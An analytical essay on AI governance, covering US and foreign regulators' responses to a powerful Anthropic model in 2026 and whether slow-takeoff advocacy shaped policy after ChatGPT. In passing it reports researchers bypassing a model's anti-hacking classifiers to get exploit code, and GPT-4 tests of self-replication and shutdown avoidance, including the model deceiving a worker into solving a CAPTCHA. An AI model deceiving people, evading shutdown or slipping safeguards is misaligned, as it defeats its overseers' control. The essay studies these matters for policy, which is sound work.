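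Trump's order had an advantage over Biden's because it defined powerful models by their abilities instead of the computation used to train them. A cheap model like DeepSeek's R1 could therefore qualify if it was good enough at hacking. But the test covered only cyber abilities. On June 10 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and AI research by AI systems that might speed up the other three.

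Several large companies welcomed the order. Altman said it "gets the balance right", and a Google executive called it an important step forward, according to the Miami Herald. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

### Comparing 56 days with 334

Biden signed his executive order 334 days after ChatGPT's release. Trump signed one 56 days after the Mythos announcement, so by this measure the US government responded about six times as fast.

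| | Biden, 2023 | Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from launch or announcement | 334 days | 56 days |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Those above an NSA threshold for cyber ability |
| Duties on AI companies | Report training plans, security measures and test results | None |
| Role of government testers | Set standards for companies' own tests | Test models that companies volunteer |

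The comparison exaggerates the difference. Trump's order dealt mainly with cybersecurity and asked companies to take part voluntarily. Biden's order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covered subjects from biological weapons to discrimination and takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register. It's also unclear when to start counting, because officials had a head start with Mythos and much of the alarm in 2023 was about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March of that year. Biden's order came 230 days after that release.

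In 2026 the administration also had AI policy work under way already, and Insurance Journal reports that Mythos led it to speed up that work. This report is better evidence that Mythos affected the order than the timing is. Anthropic also wrote at the end of June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the order's approach. Mythos probably made the order come sooner and focused it on hacking, but a similar order might have appeared anyway.

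Even after these corrections, the government's response in 2026 was fast. Officials had an order ready to sign after 44 days, even though the president disliked regulation and his advisers disagreed about the danger.

### The restrictions on Fable 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers) to block help with hacking.

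Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

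The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had taken the matter to the White House.

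Anthropic argued that this did not justify withdrawing a product. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models from three developers could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but most of the models were publicly available, so outsiders could check it. The company also warned that no developer could currently make a model impossible to trick. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, all new releases would stop.

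On June 26 the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group. Fortune (2026) describes the group as cyber defenders and infrastructure operators, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On June 30, after 18 days, the department lifted all the restrictions. Its letter removed the licence requirement even for "deemed" exports, meaning those to foreigners within the country, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

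By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) could not establish how the company had addressed the concern about foreign users. Officials may have cared mainly about the safeguards and used rules about foreigners because export law already gave them that power. Italy's data protection authority had similarly used privacy law against ChatGPT.

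Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models, report serious safeguard failures quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry standard. Companies now had a strong reason to volunteer, because the government had shown that it could take a model away from millions of users within hours. Bove notes that the threat of removal could complicate Anthropic's plan to go public. OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a government request.

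Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, found the restrictions baffling because the administration had been relaxing limits on selling advanced chips to China. Allied governments, some of which were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, lost access too. A week earlier, Trump had issued a national security memorandum to ensure that no supplier could cut off AI that the American military and intelligence agencies relied on. Just Security points out that the government had now made Anthropic cut off American allies in this way.

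Export controls would be far less useful against a model that people can download and run themselves. Forrest notes that a government cannot always reverse a release, particularly for open-source models. Axios reported in June that China was getting closer to a rival for Mythos and was still releasing downloadable models. An official worried about a downloadable model would have to act before its release, but the June 2 order gave nobody the power to do so.

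### Banks and regulators elsewhere

Financial regulators in other countries also reacted within days, mostly by calling meetings and asking banks to improve their defences. The Bank of Canada met major lenders on April 10. By April 20, South Korean regulators had met security officers from banks and insurers (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026, *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*). Singapore's central bank urged firms to fix weaknesses faster. Hong Kong's banking regulator announced a task force and a new system for testing how well banks could recover from attacks.

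Japan also created a task force of public agencies and private companies in April, and India's finance ministry told banks to coordinate their defences, according to Regulation Asia (2026). CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, at the request of the Bank of England's governor. The International Monetary Fund warned that flaws in shared systems could spread problems across many institutions, according to Linklaters.

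British officials were less clear about how worried banks should be. On April 22 an industry group convened by the Bank of England said the sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). On May 15 the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority warned that leading models already had greater cyber abilities than a skilled human. They told firms to be ready to fix many flaws quickly, but said the statement was not meant to set new expectations.

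The European Central Bank (ECB) made a firmer demand on July 7. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, its chief banking supervisor, Claudia Buch (2026), gave the largest euro-zone banks until October 31 to submit plans for dealing with AI-assisted attacks. The plans had to set out specific measures, deadlines and who was responsible. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual survey of banks' computer systems by five months.

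The ECB did not need a new AI law either, because an EU law from 2022 already required banks to manage risks to their computer systems. Buch wrote that AI was making familiar risks faster and larger, not creating entirely new ones. The letter came 91 days after the Mythos announcement, although euro-zone banks could not use Mythos to test their own systems.

Other central banks preferred not to set deadlines. On the day of the ECB's letter, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, told reporters that his approach was "not about issuing edicts", according to Francesco Canepa of Reuters. A senior Federal Reserve official called for "a lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for less risky uses of AI. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, warned that cyberattacks could cause runs on institutions that people thought insecure.

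### How Mythos differed from ChatGPT

Officials and the public could try ChatGPT at about the same time, but officials heard about the danger of Mythos in briefings, and hardly anyone outside the chosen companies could use it. Mythos was even less visible than AlphaGo, whose matches people could watch. The public mostly had to rely on what Anthropic, its partners and officials said about the model.

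Mythos therefore fits only part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It revealed the possibility of serious harm more clearly than ChatGPT had, but officials still had their usual head start over the public. They could respond quickly because the threat was specific and particular agencies were already responsible for it. A bank supervisor, for example, can ask how fast a bank repairs its software. In early 2023 it was much less obvious who should deal with a chatbot that might affect privacy, education, jobs and elections.

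A specific threat can also lead to a narrow response. Treasury officials, central banks and the NSA treated Mythos as a cybersecurity problem, and most of what they did would not help if an AI system escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon.

Voters probably put less direct pressure on governments over Mythos than over ChatGPT, since Americans' overall concern about AI hardly changed after the announcement. But Axios reported that Trump was trying to respond to growing hostility to AI, including in his own party, so public opinion may have affected how the White House used the episode.

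Officials who learn about an advance through briefings also depend on the company that built it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the government's intervention in June. Companies can gain attention and influence by presenting their products as dangerous, but by then Anthropic was not the only source of concern. Axios reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, and the British authorities had reached their own judgment about the threat. Governments that can test a model themselves can check a company's claims rather than simply trusting or ignoring them.

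### The autumn

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The result was strong evidence that AI could do original research, but unlike Mythos, it did not present regulators with an immediate threat.

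Six days later Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in September. On September 29 he and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so the accord's name does not mean that the companies had built superhuman AI.

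The accord was voluntary and provided for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and used the occasion to support rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

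Little besides timing connects the accord with the Navier–Stokes proof. The accord's audits and controls have more in common with the security policies of the spring and summer than with the proof. The White House was considering making the accord's commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026). On December 3, the White House set deadlines for the accord. The six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later, so the companies had to choose auditors before they knew all the standards they would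 have to meet.

Members of Congress wanted much stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the White House's March framework.

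| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the pause that governments refused to consider in 2023. Members of Congress were openly discussing such a power, which suggests that the Overton window had moved. But the draft had only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government still opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

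On November 3, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use, according to *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, November 2026). China's existing AI rules dealt mostly with content and consumer protection.

An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).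 The essay is not a law, but Chinese officials could now discuss extinction with less political risk, as Western politicians could after the open letters of 2023.

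## Did slow-takeoff advocacy help prepare AI governance before ChatGPT?

Gloor's commenter credited the governance work that existed before ChatGPT "in large part" to people like Christiano, who had said takeoff could be slow. This is true only if their advocacy changed beliefs about takeoff and those beliefs led people to start or fund governance work. The advocacy prepared governments only if that work also produced trained people and usable proposals by November 2022, and governments used them in 2023.

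Each of these four links needs a different kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Advocates changed beliefs about takeoff | Surveys of the same people before and after Christiano's 2018 essay |
| Those beliefs led to governance work | Grant memos, job applications and private messages from the time, showing whether people changed their plans after changing their minds |
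| The work was ready by November 2022 | Proposals, budgets and staff lists dated before ChatGPT |
| Governments used it in 2023 | Drafting files that show who suggested each provision and what they had read |

Little of this is public apart from the dated proposals and staff lists. The public cannot request records from Biden's White House until January 2030, five years after he left office. Until then the case depends on people's recollections, the order of events, and similarities between documents.

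### Changing minds about takeoff

There is good evidence that Christiano changed how people in the AI safety community thought. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says the main intellectual arguments that shifted the community's worldview came from Christiano's public writings, and names *Takeoff speeds* and *What failure looks like* as milestones. Ngo has little reason to flatter Christiano, since the same post criticises him for never publicly questioning OpenAI while he worked there. *MIRI Conversations*, a summary of the 2021 debates, also traces Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky roughly to *Takeoff speeds*, published in 2018.

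Opinion shifted gradually. When a LessWrong reader asked in 2019 for rebuttals of the essay, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that his colleagues had not had time to write a thorough one. Another person basically believed the arguments for slow takeoff but hesitated to fully accept them because many others still expected a fast one.

Hanson argued for gradual change before Christiano did, in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's picture of AI as like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors improving many technologies over decades and no single moment when it all happened. Ngo thinks Christiano built on this but was more willing to accept that general intelligence would be a very big deal, and disputed only the path to it. That probably made his version more persuasive to people already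 worried about superhuman AI.

Some people may have adopted the slow-takeoff forecast because it suited them. One LessWrong commenter remembers hearing that Yudkowsky's view was silly science fiction and that "this Paul guy" was much more sensible. The commenter would reply that Christiano's slow takeoff was like the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed, with 150 years of change in a year and a half, and attributed the preference to a bias towards whatever sounds respectable. If that is right, hopes for a career in Washington may have led some people to the forecast, rather than the forecast leading them to policy work, because a moderate-sounding forecast would be easier to repeat there.

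People could also believe the forecast without seeing what it meant for politics. One person discussing Gloor's post had read *What failure looks like* several times and thought it quite likely to be right, but had never asked how the world would get from 2021 to the situation Christiano described. They had therefore not noticed that there might be no clear moment when somebody built the first AGI.

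### From the forecast to governance work

There is much less evidence that the forecast led people to work on AI governance. Dafoe started GovAI before Christiano published the essay, and Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding the field did not depend on slow takeoff.

Open Philanthropy had given CSET more than thirty times as much as it gave GovAI directly. Even if we add to GovAI's share the whole £13.3 million for the Future of Humanity Institute, much of which paid for other research, CSET received over 80% of the total. Measured by money, the words "in large part" could be true only if the forecast motivated the CSET grants. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the first and largest of those grants did not mention takeoff. But money is a crude measure, because a small group can have more influence than a large one if it is working on the right problem when governments take an interest.

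Another test of this link is whether forecasts of a fast takeoff kept people out of governance, as we would expect if forecasts of a slow one drew people in.

Several people say it did. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that people worried about AI had underestimated how society would respond. JWS, a commenter on the post, blamed this partly on belief in "FOOM", or very fast takeoff. If takeoff is too fast for any warning, JWS wrote, "then what governments do doesn't matter". But JWS also blamed libertarian distrust of government, a habit of avoiding politics, and a tendency to treat AI risk as a purely technical problem.

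In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (late 2023), habryka and OliviaJ discussed how openly people should state their fears about AI. A commenter who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers", people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely, had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT. The commenter suggested that doomers had relied too much on their own theories, on the assumption of a fast takeoff, or on a high estimate of the danger.

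Another commenter replied that it was too early to say how much pessimism was right, but admitted having been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. The commenter knew of no policies that seemed likely to help, and disliked how eagerly effective altruists sought positions of power without knowing what they would do with them. Takeoff speed was not the main reason. The commenter felt better about people who consciously sought influence first and planned to look for good policies later. The commenter also admitted having trusted Yudkowsky's rhetoric too much, and had since learned that AI could alarm enough people to change the political situation.

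This testimony supports a weaker claim than the one Gloor's commenter made. Expecting a fast takeoff gave some people a reason to ignore governments, so Christiano may have helped by making that expectation less common. That would have removed an objection to governance work, but the testimony doesn't show that it gave people the motive to do it.

People who saw a connection between takeoff speed and AI policy also drew different conclusions from it. The reader who asked for rebuttals in 2019 wanted them partly because AI policy priorities depended on whether progress would be abrupt. This reader thought people might have more influence if it was. In that case, accepting the slow-takeoff forecast would weaken the case for policy work.

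The forecast most clearly influenced technical research. If powerful AI will resemble existing AI, it makes sense to practise safety methods on existing AI, and Christiano went to OpenAI to do this. A young researcher who found *Takeoff speeds* convincing in 2018 could as reasonably have joined an AI company as gone into government.

### What was ready in November 2022?

When ChatGPT appeared, the field had trained staff and a good deal of relevant research, but few proposals ready for a government to adopt. People in the AI safety community argued about this in July 2023, after a longtime LessWrong reader posted *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). The reader had expected the community to have media training, simple explanations for the public, and policy advocates with political contacts. The reader's model was the Federalist Society, a network of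 conservative lawyers that spent decades preparing its members for influential posts.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that he had started preparing in 2022. He expected AI models to score high enough on a broad multiple-choice exam, probably in 2023, that Google would see them as a threat to its search engine. At a rich person's party before ChatGPT, he also noticed well-connected guests becoming much more anxious about AI. So he cut back on technical work, ran a competition for essays explaining AI risk, and began writing an overview of catastrophic risks. He finished another paper and held it back for months to release it with GPT-4.

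Hendrycks predicted the surge of interest based on recent test scores, Google's commercial interests and the mood at a party. These reasons fit a gradual takeoff, but anyone could have arrived at them without reading Christiano.

Shah, who works at DeepMind, had long expected AI safety to become a mainstream subject and the quality of the debate to fall. He didn't think he could do much about public debate, so he chose to work at a company and advise people who made important decisions. He was still surprised by how suddenly things changed. If he had expected this, he would have wanted the community to have more "huge asks" ready. He had assumed its requests would gradually become more ambitious as more people were convinced.

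Expecting gradual progress in AI may even have encouraged this mistake. Someone who expects abilities to improve smoothly might naturally imagine that concern will grow smoothly too, and that there will be time to draft bold proposals when people are ready for them.

Others defended the community. One wrote that it had been tiny until 2022 and was still small, and that its most capable people, such as Matheny at CSET, were already doing sensible things. This person also argued that plans for persuading the public would have become outdated every couple of years, because nobody knew in advance what to ask for or which objections to answer.

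Another commenter rejected the premise altogether, crediting twenty years of groundwork with making AI risk a semi-respectable concern on which Britain was spending millions. This had happened even though the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks before ChatGPT's release. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and the scandal hurt the movement's reputation with officials and journalists. But an organiser of volunteers who had spent two and a half years building public information sites said the movement had "dropped the ball" on basic preparation.

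The reader who started the thread asked whether people had neglected persuasion because most of their scenarios involved a fast takeoff. One answer was that this might have played a role but was not the central factor. Most people worried about AGI had originally expected a fast takeoff, but in recent years it had become less clear that most still did.

Before ChatGPT, researchers had begun to study how governments might use computing power to govern AI. Lennart Heim, who later worked at GovAI and RAND, published a series of posts on the subject in 2021. In early 2022 Jaime Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated how much computation had gone into training 123 important AI systems. This research made it possible to say roughly where to set a threshold for training computation, but the best-known proposals for writing one into law came after ChatGPT. Muehlhauser, whose grantmaking had long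 suffered because he didn't know what to recommend, published twelve tentative policy ideas for the United States in April 2023.

### Where compute thresholds came from

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than twenty colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on how governments might regulate the most capable models. As an example of a simple rule, they suggested covering any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They thought training such a model would cost around $100 million or more. Biden's executive order used the same threshold less than four months later.

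The match suggests influence but does not prove it. Outside estimates put GPT-4 within a factor of five of that figure already, and anyone wanting a round number slightly above existing models would probably have chosen the next power of ten.

Brendan Bordelon of Politico found more direct evidence. He reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped draft the order, including its reporting requirements for powerful models, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological security. Matheny, RAND's head, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before he founded CSET. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had also worked at CSET. So people with ties to the AI safety community or its funders were close to the drafting.

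The community shared the credit with the companies. Several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Microsoft, and OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate that spring to require licences for AI. National security officials had their own experience of measuring computing power, because the export controls of October 2022 set performance limits for chips and supercomputers.

Compute thresholds rest on the idea that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. People on both sides of the takeoff debate accept that idea, so none of this makes the thresholds a product of the slow-takeoff forecast. In March 2023 Yudkowsky himself called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide limit on training compute that governments would lower over time. His proposal was far stricter than Biden's, but both regulated training compute.

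### Where dangerous-capability tests came from

Gradualists can more plausibly take credit for the tests for dangerous capabilities. Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that year. ARC began with theoretical research on how to get an AI system to report the information it has learned. In 2022 Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started a team at ARC to test whether models could do dangerous things.

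OpenAI gave Barnes's team early access to GPT-4. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the team had found early versions ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, the model pretended to be a person with poor eyesight and persuaded a hired worker to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out software.

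The idea then spread quickly. In May, Altman told the Senate that dangerous-capability tests should be part of safety standards, and gave self-replication as an example. Nine days later, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and co-authors including Christiano and Dafoe published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed such tests before companies train or release a model. In October, Biden's order asked companies for the results of any tests they had run for several dangers, including "the possibility for self-replication or propagation".

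This wording is better evidence of influence than the compute threshold is. An official who wanted safer AI would naturally think of testing it, but would be much less likely to think of checking whether it could copy itself. The companies might have developed similar tests without Christiano, since the three leading ones employed many people who worried about loss of control. But the people who first ran such tests worked at the organisation he had founded.

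The tests also fit the slow-takeoff forecast, because testing each new model for early signs of danger is useful if dangerous abilities appear in weak forms before they become overwhelming. If AI could go from harmless to unstoppable between one model and the next, a reassuring result for one model would be little evidence that the next was safe. But ARC was founded only nineteen months before ChatGPT, so its work cannot explain why the older governance groups existed. ARC's work is stronger evidence that slow-takeoff advocates shaped what governments did than that they created the field.

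### Who staffed the institutes?

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a research team led by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 about a race to build "God-like AI". The institute was able to hire people who had spent years on AI governance and safety. Jade Leung, who had helped start GovAI and then worked on governance at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving joined as a research director. Ngo names him alongside Christiano as an author of one of the main proposals for supervising AI more capable than the people checking it.

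Christiano had roles in both countries. In September 2023 he joined the advisory board of Hogarth's team, which also worked with Barnes's group. That group became an independent organisation called METR the same year. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute, where he was to design and run tests of frontier models.

His appointment came too late to have shaped Biden's order, and it was controversial. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some staff at NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, had threatened to resign over the appointment because of his links to effective altruism. The AI safety community supplied the American institute's chief technical expert, but its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on economic policy in the White House.

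Christiano's career is the strongest single piece of evidence for a connection between slow-takeoff advocacy and government action. He made the best-known argument for slow takeoff, founded the organisation that developed an important early set of tests, then advised one government and worked for another. But his career doesn't show why other people took up governance, and governments may have wanted him for his expertise in language models, regardless of his views on takeoff.

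### The critics in the press

Journalists who disliked the AI safety community's influence helped document it. In September 2023, Laurie Clarke of Politico described how people connected with effective altruism were shaping Sunak's plans for AI. The following month, Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Horizon grew out of the fellowship Open Philanthropy set up in 2021.

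Critics told Politico that these networks drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. They also feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors, and pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to those companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The criticism raises a serious question about who should pay for advice to governments. It supports only part of the commenter's claim about takeoff, because it shows that funders had people in place when politicians became interested, but not that those funders or fellows expected a slow takeoff. A fellow's presence in a senator's office is also weaker evidence of influence than a provision the fellow drafted.

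The commenter who criticised "doomers" thought, by contrast, that outsiders undervalued the Washington advisers' work because the people who contributed to successes such as executive orders could not talk about it. That may be true, but the same silence makes it hard for outsiders to disprove exaggerated claims of influence. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo's retrospective, suggests that people who work quietly may give up clear thinking about politics to fit in.

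### Would governments have acted anyway?

Barnett published his argument two days after Biden signed the order. The order, the open letters and the Bletchley summit cast doubt on the assumption in many stories about AI risk that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. He thought AI was unlikely to become dangerous without visible warning signs, so governments would have time to study the problem and tighten the rules as evidence accumulated.

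Barnett said in the comments that governments generally regulate frightening new technologies by default, though not always thoughtfully. He therefore advised effective altruists to put less effort into raising public alarm and more into ensuring that regulation is well designed. He also suggested they look for problems that governments would probably neglect, such as value drift, the possibility that the values guiding society gradually change for the worse.

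Barnett's argument is gradualist, but it gives people less reason to campaign for regulation. If AI gives plenty of warning and governments respond to warnings, they will adopt many of the rules without help from the AI safety community.

Some readers replied that the measures of 2023 had taken a huge amount of organised effort, much of it by that community. Ulrik Horn suggested that politicians were acting partly because effective altruists had funded work on AI for years. He cited a ranking of think tanks on AI policy that placed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute above the much older Chatham House. Siebe Rozendal looked at the ranking's method and warned against relying on it, since some little-known institutes also ranked high. But he agreed that groups such as CSET had done much of the early work, and that this made it easier for respected scientists like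 Bengio to study the arguments and speak openly.

SammyDMartin thought the pessimists had misread the government inaction of earlier years. By 2021 the importance of AI seemed obvious to them, so they assumed governments were incapable of dealing with it. He thought most officials had not understood the evidence and would act on it once they did, though not necessarily well. Britain, for example, was already planning tests for deceptive AI before anyone had seen a clear real-world case. If he is right, ChatGPT got officials to understand the evidence after years of briefings had failed to. But they would still need someone to explain what to test for.

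Barnett answered that he wanted to move effort to the problems governments were least likely to solve by default, not to encourage complacency. Harrison Durland asked for historical cases showing how often political talk leads to real action, and worried that governments would delay, weaken or redirect their measures before moving on to the next crisis. Much of what Durland feared has since happened, most obviously when Trump revoked Biden's order. In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* listed the failure of many of the AI safety community's governance plans among its reasons for pessimism. So Barnett was right that governments would act without years of further campaigning, but too confident that they would keep adjusting their rules as the evidence grew.

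A commenter replying to Gloor could easily imagine a world in which ChatGPT convinced politicians that AI was helpful and safe, respected scientists stayed silent about extinction, and Britain held a summit about innovation. The Paris summit of 2025 came close to that. It shows that governments could welcome AI warmly, and that the advocates could not prevent this after two more years of work.

### What China can show

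China offers a partial test, because its government regulated AI early even though the Western AI safety community had little influence there. One of Barnett's readers, who suggested this comparison, thought Chinese officials had probably required chatbot tests because testing is common sense, not because they had listened to ARC. But the reader thought Biden's order did show the influence of people worried about catastrophe, and that without them it would have looked more like the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

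| | China's 2023 chatbot rules | Biden's 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Must companies assess some models? | Yes, if a public service could sway opinion | They must report the results of safety tests |
| Main dangers assessed | Banned content, discrimination, violations of privacy and other rights | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control |
| Compute threshold | None | 10²⁶ operations |
| Asks about self-replication | No | Yes |

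The comparison shows that a government can regulate chatbots within months without a campaign about extinction. It also suggests that advocates influenced what Western governments regulated more than whether they regulated, since China's rules contain nothing like the order's most distinctive provisions.

The gap in the table cannot be attributed to advocacy alone, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. China's government, for example, already controlled online speech and had its own reasons to worry about what chatbots would say. China also had some early warnings about advanced AI. A reader pointed out that a Chinese standards institute called in 2018 for regulation of AI that might threaten humanity, and that a 2019 paper from the country's cybersecurity standards committee mentioned algorithms that could improve themselves.

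The *Blueprint* may be a better comparison, since the same administration published it a year before the order. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so some of the new attention to powerful models would probably have come even without the advocates.

A similar doubt applies to the Australian government's plan for an AI safety institute. A commenter in *The AI people have been right a lot* thought the advocacy group Good Ancestors had probably contributed to the plan, but suspected that it might have gone ahead anyway because the government's statements mostly emphasised deepfake pornography and threats to jobs.

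### Other causes

Several of the most important measures had little to do with slow-takeoff advocates. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT under privacy law, and it would have had the same powers without any writing about takeoff. The EU began working on its AI Act before ChatGPT because of concerns such as safety and discrimination.

Researchers who studied existing harms also had a strong claim to have influenced parts of Biden's order, which covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as catastrophic risks. Buolamwini, whose work had drawn attention to bias in face-analysis software, was among the AI experts who met Biden in June 2023. The order's sections on discrimination, privacy and workers' rights continue the work of the *Blueprint*, which predates ChatGPT.

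Rivalry with China explains much of the American interest in powerful models. Matheny and Buchanan both worked on national security. An official who feared Chinese theft of American models would want to know how companies protected them, and might support reporting requirements without expecting any takeoff. Most of CSET's influence probably came through this concern, so the extent of that influence is poor evidence for the commenter's claim.

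Advocacy by people who feared a *fast* takeoff is the rival cause that most directly challenges the claim. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and his institute at Oxford housed GovAI for several years. The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles of 2017 called for strict controls on AI that rapidly improves itself, and the institute later lobbied over the AI Act and organised the pause letter. Open Philanthropy chose to work on AI partly because it feared rapid progress. These organisations had different forecasts, but none needed Christiano's slow-takeoff forecast to start their work.

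If nobody had argued for slow takeoff, GovAI, CSET and the Future of Life Institute would probably still have existed by 2022, although they might have attracted fewer people and had less patient funders. The early tests of whether models could replicate themselves seem less likely to have happened without Christiano and the organisation he founded.

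## Does showing people capable AI early make the transition safer or only faster?

ChatGPT made most politicians pay attention to AI, whatever slow-takeoff advocates did for AI governance. OpenAI says it releases AI early so that society can adapt gradually. Critics answer that the releases mainly attracted money and competitors, and that dangerous AI will now arrive sooner.

### The case for gradual release

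OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* came out in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. In it, Altman argues that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems lets people learn by using them what AI does well and badly, adapt the economy and regulate AI while the stakes are still fairly low. He says OpenAI also learns from each release, which matters because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. He adds that releasing weaker systems first should mean developers face fewer situations where they have only "one shot to get it right".

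OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. Altman wrote that the company would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for example by speeding up an unsafe race. He also expected the final stages of the transition to be quick even if it started slowly.

The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now sees its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution", which came from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can release AI gradually by starting with a few users and adding more as it learns about the harms, instead of opening it to everyone on the first day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

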